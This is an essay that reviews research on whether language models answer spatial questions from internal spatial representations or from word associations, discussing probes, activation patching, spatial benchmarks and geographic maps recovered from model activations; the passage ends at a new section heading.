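# Do language models solve spatial tasks with spatial representations or with cues in the text?

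## Spatial tasks in text and three ways to answer them

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of writing and produces text one piece at a time. People ask these models many spatial questions, such as which chair is nearest the window, which way to turn at the church, or what lies north of the river. Even models that take in only text answer many of these questions correctly, and researchers disagree about how. Some think the models rely on spatial words and familiar associations. Others think they build an internal representation of how the things described are arranged. A third view is that they calculate correctly over symbols without anything like a map.

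A very small example is enough to set the three views apart:

> A is left of B. B is above C. Where is A from C?

Treat each relation as a step on squared paper, with x growing to the right and y growing upward. "Left of" is then a step of (−1, 0) and "above" a step of (0, 1). Going from C to A means taking both steps:

(−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1)

So A is up and to the left of C.

The sum depends on the convention that "left of" means straight left. In ordinary English, a lamp can be left of a bed and also much lower. If each phrase fixes the order along only one axis, the two sentences don't determine where A is relative to C. The lengths of the steps don't affect the answer here, since three left and seven up is still up and to the left, but they do determine it for "A is left of B, B is right of C". Test designers therefore fix the steps in advance. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*,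 An, Yang and colleagues (2026) give every relation a vector of length one, add the vectors along a chain of objects and take the correct answer from the total. No sentence in their test relates the first object directly to the last, so a model cannot look the answer up.

### Four routes to "up and to the left"

The simplest method, lexical echo, repeats the prompt's direction words. Here they are "left" and "above", and joining them gives the correct answer without working out where the three letters are. The method fails if the item is reworded as "B is right of A. C is below B." The layout is the same, but the echo is now "right and below", the opposite of the correct answer.

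Semantic association means answering from what usually goes together in text. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026), a benchmark of spatial questions in plain text, gives the example of a model that places a bed near a wall because the two words often occur together, not because it has worked out the room's geometry. Single letters offer few such associations, although A comes before C in the alphabet and English runs from left to right, which hints that A is left of C. Ordinary nouns offer many more. If the chimney is left of the skylight and the skylight is above the cellar, anyone who knows houses can put the chimney above the cellar without reading either sentence. Lexical echo and semantic association are both "text cues" because the answer comes from the words and not from the spatial arrangement they describe.

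Symbolic composition derives the answer by combining the stated relations under rules. *DecompSR* (2025), a dataset of multi-step spatial puzzles, assigns *left* the offset (−1, 0), *top* the offset (0, 1) and *top_left* the offset (−1, 1). Flipping both signs reverses a relation, so "B is right of A" becomes the equivalent "A is left of B". A simpler version replaces the numbers with a table of entries such as "left of, then above, gives above-left". The result is correct and takes the form of another derived statement.

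A model with a spatial representation would instead form an internal state whose structure mirrors the arrangement, with a place for each of A, B and C. It could then answer "Where is C from A?" from those places, without a new derivation. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests what to look for. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity for "above" and for "left", added the two averages, and measured the angle between the sum and the average for "above-left". They found clear compositional structure of this kind in a small part of the model's internal space. But additive relations would be just as useful to a model that calculates symbolically, since the offsets in *DecompSR* add in the same way.

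All four routes can lead to the same written answer, and so can a lucky guess among eight directions, so one correct answer is almost no evidence of which route a model took. Even in principle, the distinction between symbols and maps is sometimes unclear. The *DecompSR* rules, for example, go on to derive a location for every object, and a full table of locations is already much of a map. Psychologists have debated a similar distinction for decades in asking whether mental images have a picture-like format.

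### Layouts, cues and frames of reference

The layout is the arrangement of objects or places that a text describes, so "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" give the same layout. A spatial-relation cue is wording or structure in the prompt that states a spatial relation directly, such as the phrase "left of", a coordinate pair like (3, 5), or a list of which rooms connect. The term is easy to confuse with "text cues", which are ways of answering. A spatial-relation cue is part of the prompt, and even a model that builds a perfect internal map has to read it.

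Words like "left" also need a frame of reference to fix their meaning. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a fork and a spoon on a table. "The fork is to the left of the spoon" is egocentric because the viewer's body fixes the direction, so the sentence is false from the other side of the table. "The fork is to the north of the spoon" is allocentric because the environment fixes the direction, so the sentence is true from any side. The intrinsic frame uses an object's own front and back, as in "the boy is at the front of the truck", an example from *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996). That sentence is true wherever the viewer stands, but finding the boy requires knowing which way the truck faces.

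Researchers classify these frames differently. Majid and colleagues count object-centred directions as allocentric, while Jiang and colleagues count them as egocentric. A finding that models do well in one frame and badly in another can therefore depend on how the study classified object-centred directions. Everyday sentences can also leave the frame unclear. "The ball is behind the car" can mean that the ball is on the far side of the car from the viewer or that it is at the car's rear. According to *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), English defaults to the viewer's frame when nothing else settles the meaning.

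Vectors can also be added only if they share a frame. Levinson notes that viewer-based and compass-based relations support chained inference, while intrinsic ones do not. If A is at B's left side and B is at C's front, A could be almost anywhere around C unless we know which way B is facing.

Levinson describes an experiment with real objects that has nearly the same form as the item with letters. In one version, participants saw a cube to the right of a cone on one table. They then turned 180 degrees to a second table, where a cylinder stood to the right of the cube. Back at the first table, they had to place the cylinder beside the cone. Dutch speakers consistently used their own left and right, which puts the cylinder on the right. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that uses "uphill" and "downhill" as fixed bearings, tended to use those bearings, which puts the cylinder on the left,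 though they were less consistent. Neither group made a mistake, because they combined the same two observations in different frames of reference.

Texts also differ in how much geometry they contain. They can give topological information, about what connects to what, or metric information, about distance and direction. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) contrasts the London Tube map, which shows how stations link up but is not to scale, with a sailor's chart, on which distances and angles are accurate enough to fix a position. "The hall connects to the kitchen and the study" is topological, like the Tube map, while "The kitchen is four metres east of the hall" is metric, like the chart. The labelled graph that Chrastil and Warren (2014) propose for human navigation in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* is between the two. It is a network of places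 with rough local distances and angles, which need not be consistent across the whole network.

The item with A, B and C is in between, since it gives directions but no distances. *SpaRC and SpaRP* (2024), a study of spatial reasoning in text, covers such cases by sorting relations into topological, directional and distance types. The distinction matters for testing because a model could get every doorway in a house right but not the direction of the kitchen. A question about direction would expose this gap, while a question about the route could be answered from the doorways alone.

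### What a spatial representation has to do

The human standard of comparison comes from psychology. In the 1940s Edward Tolman concluded from the behaviour of rats in mazes that they acquire a cognitive map, "something like a field map of the environment", and not just a string of turns. For layouts that people learn from language, Tversky, in *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, prefers the term spatial mental model. Such a model is a coherent record of coarse relations that lets a person draw inferences and change perspective, but it may not contain accurate distances. The idea rests partly on experiments with people who read spatial descriptions.

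A language model's representation is genuinely spatial only if its structure mirrors the layout, the model uses it to produce answers, and the model reuses it across questions and wordings.

Mirroring a layout's structure is a stronger requirement than carrying information about it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines the weaker notion with a standard formula, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H measures how uncertain a variable is. X carries information about Y whenever knowing Y makes X less uncertain, and the relation is symmetric. By that measure, a copy of the prompt's wording carries everything the prompt says about the layout, and lexical echo needs only such a copy. The structural theories that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) surveys require a system's internal states to mirror the structure of what they represent. Jeffery's test for a map is that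 operations on it correspond to operations in the world, so that an animal can learn from the map that two places adjoin without walking there.

Whether a model uses the information in its internal state is a separate question from whether the information is there. Yetman gives the example of a person who can only use a paper map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, and so isn't using what it records about the streets. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model's internal state mistakenly places A to the right of C. If the model is using that state, it should make the predictable mistake of answering "up and to the right".

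Researchers disagree about whether a model must reuse the same representation across tasks. Yetman requires only robust behaviour, which persists through small changes in conditions. He offers his conditions as sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. An and colleagues set a higher standard. They compared the internal features behind three families of task (relations between objects, changes of heading, and sequences of movements) and found an overlap of only 12 to 18 percent. They contrasted this fragmentation with biological maps, which they describe as supporting many computations from one shared base.

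Jeffery's review casts doubt on the contrast. Recordings of single neurons, mostly in rodents, suggest that the mammalian map is itself made of fragments, accurate about distance in some places and not in others, and that several maps sometimes cover the same area. If a rat has no single map, the lack of one is a poor reason to deny that a language model has any map. It seems fair to require only that the model use the same internal state to answer "Where is A from C?", "Where is C from A?" and the reworded item. The answer also depends partly on how representation is defined. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that there may be no single concept of representation that satisfies even all of them.

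### Looking inside a model

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. If the model has a layout of A, B and C, that layout must be somewhere in the activations.

A linear probe is a way of searching. Researchers collect the activations h from one layer over many descriptions, along with the quantity they hope to find, here the offset y from C to A. They then fit a weight matrix W and a constant b so that

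y = Wh + b

comes as close as possible to the true offsets, and try the fitted formula on descriptions they held back. The usual score, R², is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the probe has found nothing of use. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, An and colleagues fitted probes for relative position on 2,000 English descriptions and tested them on 200 more. The best layer scored 0.37, so a little over a third of the squared error was gone. That is real information about position, though a long way from a clean set of coordinates.

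Information that a linear function can read is in what Baker and colleagues call a usable format, but a good probe score does not show whether the model uses it. Showing that requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change or remove an activation and check whether the answer changes. One common method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. When An and colleagues did this in the movement task, the model's answers shifted towards the path that belonged to the inserted state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18, and patches in the final layers did very little.

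Patching can also mislead, as the item with A, B and C shows. Inserting activations from "A is right of B. B is above C." into the original run may well move the answer from up-left to up-right, but perhaps only because the patch carries over the word "right". A better source is "B is left of A. B is above C.", which also puts A up and to the right of C but uses the same direction words as the original. If the answer still moves to up-right, lexical echo cannot be the reason. Symbolic composition still could be, since a calculation over offsets might hold (1, 1) as an intermediate result exactly where the patch was inserted.

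## The view that models answer from word associations

A model could answer many spatial questions well without representing any layout in its activations, because ordinary writing often says where things are. For example, it usually places lamps on tables and fridges in kitchens. People who hold the association view argue that a model trained on enough such sentences can answer from these regularities, so a good benchmark score may be weak evidence that it understands space.

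Asking models about a scene without showing it to them measures how well they can answer from regularities alone. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, on 994 questions about real scanned rooms. Random guessing would score 28 percent. Without pictures, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.1 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 42.1 percent, though some of their lead over chance may come from sensible guesses at typical distances. When the models were shown views along an ideal route through each room, their scores rose to 85.6 and 89.7 percent. General knowledge of rooms therefore added about 15 points to the chance score, and seeing the particular room added more than 40.

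### What word statistics contain

The idea is older than large language models. *From Topic Networks to Distributed Cognitive Maps* (2020) cites a 2009 article by Louwerse and Zwaan called *Language encodes geographical information* and a later article that makes the same claim about Tolkien's Middle-earth.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the mathematics. Let P_i be how often word i occurs, and P_ij how often words i and j occur close together. For place names, they assume that

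P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij)

where d_ij is the distance between the two places and C depends on that distance alone. Older word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from counts like these. They give each word a vector, and the dot product of two vectors comes close to log(P_ij / P_i P_j). Under the assumption this equals log C(d_ij), so the dot products depend only on distance and the vectors have to reflect how the places are arranged. A linear probe can then read off latitude and longitude.

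The same theory correctly predicts that the months of the year form a circle. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

This result strengthens the association view but also makes it harder to distinguish from the view that models use spatial representations. If co-occurrence alone can produce map-like geometry, then finding that geometry among a model's city names isn't evidence against the association view. But the theory covers places that the training text mentions often. It doesn't explain how a model could place A, B and C in a layout that first appears in the prompt, since no earlier text gives their positions.

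Associations also seem to predict what a room contains better than where things stand in it. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, generate furnished rooms as coordinates, then compared these with real rooms. The models' choice of objects and room sizes followed the type of room, but their distances between furniture and walls did not follow the differences between real bedrooms, offices and living rooms. Miura then used the generated rooms to guide a simulated search for an object. This guide reduced searching by only 10 to 32 percent as much as one built from real rooms, or up to 58 percent as much after spatial smoothing of both guides.

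### SpatialText

Jiang and colleagues designed SpatialText to detect models that answer from how objects are typically arranged. Its main part uses annotators' descriptions of photographs of bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and classrooms. The researchers say they chose 100 photographs, 20 of each kind of room, but later give the number of scenes as 105 without explaining the difference.

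The 485 questions about these scenes have five levels:

- **Retrieval:** facts that the description states.
- **Static:** where objects are in a fixed scene.
- **Perspective:** where things are after the observer moves or the reference system changes.
- **Geometry:** alignment, and what blocks the view of what.
- **Dynamics:** routes, hypothetical changes and contradictions.

The descriptions are egocentric, allocentric or a hybrid, such as a clock direction combined with a compass direction. The researchers tested seven small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 for reference. They told models without built-in reasoning to think step by step and construct a mental map. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by level and frame.

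| Model | Retrieval | Static | Perspective | Geometry | Dynamics | Egocentric | Allocentric | Hybrid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91 | 75 | 86 | 74 | 77 | 59 | 89 | 76 | 81 |
| OpenPangu-Embedded-7B | 91 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 72 | 52 | 81 | 64 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 69 | 62 | 60 | 65 | 57 | 80 | 60 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74 | 52 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 39 | 66 | 56 | 59 |
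| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 54 | 55 | 44 | 60 | 48 | 64 | 54 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 85 | 45 | 39 | 37 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 36 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 42 | 34 | 53 | 41 | 41 | 52 | 44 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 19 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 26 | 32 |
| *Number of questions* | 81 | 130 | 117 | 62 | 95 | 46 | 231 | 208 | 485 |

Every model did best on retrieval questions and did better with allocentric descriptions than with egocentric ones. The gap between retrieval and other questions was largest with egocentric descriptions, where DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 13 of 14 retrieval questions correctly but only 12 of 28 static ones. With allocentric descriptions, it answered 89 percent of the static questions correctly.

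Jiang and colleagues conclude that models fail badly at egocentric perspective transformation, and call this strong evidence that models rely on word co-occurrence. The results in their table support a much weaker conclusion. The perspective level of their test contains no egocentric descriptions, and four of the eight models did better on it than on static questions. The researchers also write that mid-tier models fell below 40 percent at this level, but the three models they call mid-tier scored between 55 and 62 percent.

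That leaves a large gap on 28 static questions, which may have another cause. The egocentric descriptions include object-centred directions, so "to the left of the bed" may mean the bed's own left. A model that took it as the viewer's left would be marked wrong even if it had the layout right.

The second part of the benchmark has 80 scenes generated by a program. The scenes have two or three dimensions and give complete or incomplete information, with 20 scenes for each combination. The researchers mention 12 questions per scene, but their results cover 1,592 questions, or almost 20 per scene. In the incomplete scenes, some relations cannot be determined, and a good model should recognise this. The paper reports only totals for each type of scene, with no separate score for the questions about those relations.

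When information was missing, overall accuracy fell for some models and rose for others. Qwen3-8B, the best of the seven small models, fell from 85.5 to 80.0 percent in two dimensions and from 78.2 to 70.4 in three. Gemma-2-9B rose from 41.5 to 49.8 and from 43.8 to 48.5. Jiang and colleagues call such rises a paradox of omniscience and attribute them to a failure to integrate a full set of relations. However, accuracy rose in only six of the fourteen comparisons, and the rises may have a simpler explanation. A model that often answers "can't tell" gets credit for it only when the scene is incomplete. That would explain why Qwen2.5-7B, when asked for the relation between two objects in three dimensions, answered correctly in none of 100 complete cases but in 28 of 100 incomplete ones.

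Current models also differ in how often they answer "can't tell," and the differences have little to do with spatial skill. Liu and colleagues removed every view of some objects and then asked models about those objects. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score when models explored the rooms for themselves, never declined such a question. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84 percent of them, but it also left 39 percent of the answerable questions unanswered.

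### The "bed-north" error

Jiang and colleagues' main example of association is the "bed-north" error. They describe two versions of it but do not report how often either occurs. In one, models assume that a bed faces north or lines up with the main wall, whatever the text says. In the other, a person lies on their back with their head to the north, and models wrongly put west on the person's left.

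For someone lying face up with their head to the north, east is on the left. West would be correct for someone standing and facing north. The wrong answer fits the association view, because left and west go together on every map with north at the top. It fits a mistake in rotation just as well, because a model might represent the layout but treat "head to the north" as if it meant "facing north".

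Turning the person so that the head points east would distinguish the two mistakes. The correct answer would then be south. A model that rotated the person incorrectly would answer north, which is on the left of someone standing and facing east, while a model that associated left with west would still answer west.

The same doubt applies to viewpoint failures in general, which *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) also examines. A model can fail because it has no representation of the layout or because it has one and can't rotate it. There is some evidence that small models are weak at the rotation. An and colleagues could partly recover relative position from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a linear probe, but the same method recovered nothing about orientation (R² was about zero). The model answered 28 percent of the English orientation questions correctly. A linear probe can miss information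 stored in a more complicated format, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An and colleagues also found that small models' wrong answers about orientation tend towards north and east, which they attribute to how common those words are. But word frequency and word association would cause different errors. A model that favours common words should overuse the same direction whatever the question. If a model instead associates left with west, it presumably also associates right with east, so its errors should depend on whether the question mentions left or right.

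Testing either explanation requires counting words in the training text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) searched for phrases such as "left of", "right of" and "under", and discarded uses that aren't spatial, like "jeans under $25". A similar count for the "bed-north" error would measure how often "left" appears near each compass word. If the association view is right, those counts should predict which wrong answers a model gives among questions that need the same rotation. Removing the direction words from the descriptions would be another test.

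### What pictures add, and what they confuse

Pictures allow a cleaner control because an experimenter can change the words without changing the scene. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model could reliably choose between two directions, such as left and right, but failed when offered a third, such as "behind". They found 55 cases across seven open models in which the extra direction word cut accuracy by at least 80 points. The average drop in these cases was 97.8 points, compared with 16.7 when the added word was irrelevant ("quartz", "violin" or "lantern"). Because the researchers selected for large drops, the 97.8-point average doesn't represent typical behaviour, but the comparison still shows that adding a spatial word can reduce accuracy more than adding an irrelevant option does.

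A linear probe recovered the true spatial relation from the models' activations in 99.8 percent of the cases they got wrong. The probe's accuracy fell below chance when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one, so its results didn't come from the question alone. An error caused by word association therefore doesn't show that a model lacks spatial information.

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested whether models' answers stay the same when a question is reworded. Their dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 images of two objects side by side on a table. They chose largely unrelated objects, such as a blender and a screwdriver, so semantic associations would be almost no help in answering. Three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters answered eight kinds of question, many of them in logically equivalent versions.

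When A was on the left, the three models together answered "Is A to the left of, or to the right of, B?" correctly 89 percent of the time, but "Is A to the right of, or to the left of, B?" only 66 percent of the time. Questions about B showed the same advantage when the correct option came first, which looks like the models repeating the first direction word. But when the researchers added "inside of" as a third option, accuracy on the four versions ranged only from 69 to 76 percent. A simple rule of repeating the first direction word can't explain why the order effect nearly vanished.

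One of the models, InstructBLIP, simply favored the word "left". When it had to fill in the missing direction between two objects, it was correct 92 percent of the time when the answer was "left" and 12 percent of the time when the answer was "right".

Khemlani and colleagues also replaced each image with two sentences saying which object was on which side. When asked to fill in both names in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]", Llama 3.2 scored 26 percent from images and 96 percent from text. Much of the difficulty with images therefore came from identifying the relation in the picture. The high scores on text do not prove that a model represents the layout, however. The researchers point out that one of the questions used the same wording as the description, so a model could answer it by matching words.

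Other work shows that reliance on the picture varies by direction. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures with a plain grey image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on left and right fell from 82 percent to 49, about chance, but its accuracy on above and below was 59 percent with the picture and 60 without. The model recognised nearly every case of "above" but only about 40 percent of the cases of "below". The researchers call this a default to "above", but a model that always answered "above" would never get "below" right. Something in the questions must have helped, presumably the names of the objects, which would be semantic association in the strict sense.

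It is often hard to tell what causes a model's errors with pictures. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, swapped the two objects in a question, which should reverse the answer. Between 64 and 93 percent of the models' wrong answers about left–right and up–down stayed the same after the swap. The model may be biased toward one word, fail to find the objects, or report which side of the picture the first object is on and ignore the second. A shortcut can also be purely visual, such as treating whatever is higher in the image as farther away.

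### Current models

Most of these results come from small models, and stronger ones do much better. On the test in *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), which targets the "higher means farther" shortcut, GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent by default and 95.3 percent with reasoning enabled. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) used pairs of images and captions that differ only in where the objects are, and only the top reasoning models could solve them.

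*Seeking in Space* provides the most useful recent evidence on viewpoint, using pairs of linked questions. One question might ask what is to your left if you stand at the stool and face the washing machine. The other swaps the two objects, so the correct answers are mirror images. Given all the evidence, GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers that weren't mirror images in 1.9 percent of pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 5.7 percent. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B did so in 80.4 percent, where chance is about 75 percent. The test had only 53 pairs, and it used pictures, so it doesn't show what the same models do with text alone. But the results are evidence against a general claim that language models can't change viewpoint.

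Some of the remaining errors look like failed rotations. In one episode that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-6.1 Terra had to say where a cutting board was relative to the model's starting position. The correct answer was "back-right". The model had since turned to face almost the opposite way, so the board appeared on the left of its current view. It answered "back-left", which has the correct depth but uses the side from the current view.

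## The view that models build an internal map

People who think models build internal maps usually begin with the training task. A model learns to predict text, and much of that text depends on where things are, including statements about which country a border town faces or what its weather is like in March. Among 40,000 places there are about 800 million pairs, and a model could store the distance and direction for each pair separately. It could also calculate them from two coordinates per place, or 80,000 numbers in all. Since a model has a limited number of parameters, training should favour the coordinates.

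Othello offers a precedent. Researchers trained models only on the moves of games and then found the state of the board in the activations. But legal moves in Othello depend on the exact position of the pieces, while ordinary text rarely depends on details as exact as the latitude of Lyon. If rough associations predict text almost as well as a map does, training does little to push a model toward building one.

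### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They compiled the names of 39,585 places worldwide, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including towns, lakes and buildings. They ran each name through the models and saved the activations at its last fragment. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. The table shows the probes' R² on places left out of the fitting, at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

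| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones, so the information seems to be encoded linearly. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests the name alone is enough for the model to retrieve the location.

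Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe can create a map that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model has only a yes-or-no feature f_c for each country c. A probe could then compute

latitude = Σ (latitude of c) × f_c

and place every town at the centre of its country. The geography would be in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted to the true coordinates.

To test whether the probes could locate places in regions they hadn't been fitted on, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted them with whole regions left out. They measured a place's error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving a region out raised its error from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries, from 0.12 to 0.19 for US states, and from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance, for New York boroughs. The probes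 generally put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features, and noted that a hierarchy of regional features could still explain the results.

They also found single neurons whose activity follows a place's location. In Llama-2-7B, they set two of these neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts where predictions worsened most for each. All ten contexts described climates for one neuron, and the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the contexts for the other. The neurons clearly affect predictions, but these predictions require a region or climate zone, not a position. Their most direct intervention fixed a "time neuron" at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They report no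 matching experiment for space.

### A map from newspapers

Fourteen years earlier, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, had produced a rough map without a large language model. For each pair of 50 large US cities, they measured how similar the contexts of the two names were in samples from three newspapers. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that names with similar contexts were close together. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, their average map scored 0.56, although the students scored much higher than the newspapers when latitude and longitude were scored separately.

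Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work and replied that such studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they didn't try simple word vectors on their much longer list.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compares word vectors with two language models at predicting the latitude and longitude of places. The simplest vectors came from GloVe, a word-embedding model like word2vec, and were averaged over the words in a place's name. A second set, from Wikipedia2Vec, has one vector per Wikipedia article, so two towns with the same name have different vectors. The table shows results for 5,984 places left out of the fitting. Where it gives a pair of figures, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

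| Source of the vectors | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Simple word associations carry a lot of information about where places are. The vectors for the names of eastern places are close to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many such hints to estimate a place's location, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

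Barenholtz also calculated how accurately each place's coordinates could be predicted from the average position in its country alone. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2's scores. An R² of 0.9 on a worldwide list is therefore weak evidence that a model represents location more finely than by country.

This doesn't mean Llama-2 encodes only country labels, however. Its median error is less than a third of that of the article vectors, even though those vectors were each already tied to a specific place. Pythia only matches the article vectors on R², but its median error is half theirs. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53, probably because a probe fitted to the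 whole world gains almost all its accuracy from getting the country right, and so captures little of the order of places within each country. Country labels also can't explain the R² of 0.80 on Gurnee and Tegmark's US list, since every place on it is in the same country. State labels might, but Barenholtz didn't test that list.

When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every set of vectors were less accurate than guessing the average position. This doesn't rule out a map, because a linear probe might fail here even on well-ordered vectors. Karkada and colleagues theorize that the vectors encode position as slow waves, roughly sines and cosines of the coordinates. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a wave becomes inaccurate beyond that stretch.

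*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) also shows why a probe score needs a baseline. Its probe recovered the coordinates of Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, but it still scored about 0.5 on an untrained network. The paper does not show that the model uses this layout. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) applied a different method to Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and found approximate locations but not precise values.

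### Is a map learned from text still a map?

Defenders of internal maps can accept that the geography comes from word statistics, since a model trained only on text has no other source. What matters to them is why the statistics have this shape. Karkada and colleagues answer with a model of seasonal words, and suggest that geography works similarly. Let t be the time of year that a text is about, and let word i be most common around time t_i:

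P(i | t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives the formula for place names, P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij), with d_ij now the gap between the two words' seasons. The pattern of co-occurrence exists because texts are about particular times. Replace the season with a location, and vectors that capture the co-occurrences also capture the arrangement of places behind them. A surveyor's map is likewise computed from angles, and nobody concludes that it is only a map of angles.

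People's own maps also seem to owe something to language. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, defined a city's "linguistic latitude" as

cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

where each cosine measures how similar two word vectors are. This also gets round a limitation of Louwerse and Zwaan's method, which can't tell north from south. The researchers then asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was farther north. Real latitude predicted the students' accuracy better, but linguistic latitude predicted their response times better. The result held when 41 other students had to name a dot on a map of Italy, though the advantage for response times was small. If traces of language disqualified a map, many human maps would fail too.

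Sorting places by region wouldn't rule out an internal map either. Louwerse and Zwaan cite an older finding that people misjudge whether Reno is west of San Diego. It is, but people seem to reason from the positions of the states, and Nevada is mostly east of California.

Much of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides accept that text contains geographic information and that a linear function can recover some of it from a model's activations. Calling the result a map rather than a set of statistics doesn't change any prediction about what the model will do. The factual questions are how detailed the spatial arrangement is and whether the model uses it to answer questions. Word vectors don't answer questions on their own, so in studies of them, only the researcher's probe turns the vectors into positions.

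### Changing a city's location inside the model

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested use directly, two months after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. They studied two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. After fitting probes for the coordinates of cities, they edited the activations h in small steps,

h_new = h − ∂L/∂h

where L is the distance between the probe's prediction and a chosen location. Repeating the step moves the city, as the probe locates it, towards that location. Reversing the sign moves it away from the true one.

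They first trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Edits that moved a city towards its true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits that moved it away lowered accuracy, and random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

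Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-Neo's own predictions by having it complete the statement that a city "is located in the country of". Eighty steps in the twelfth layer towards the city's true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away from it cut accuracy by about 50 points, to almost zero. They suggest that the model was already performing near its limit, so better coordinates helped little.

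The results show that later layers depend on something in the directions the probe found, but not that it is a pair of coordinates. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, almost all the variation in coordinates lies between countries, so an edit that moves a city from Japan to Argentina probably also changes whatever marks it as Japanese, and the question was about countries. A much better test would be to move a city within its own country and then ask which of two towns is farther north. The large drop is also ambiguous, because pushing an activation far enough from its normal range can break the model. The random-noise comparison would help to rule this out, but the paper describes it only for the classifier.

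### Stored geography and newly described scenes

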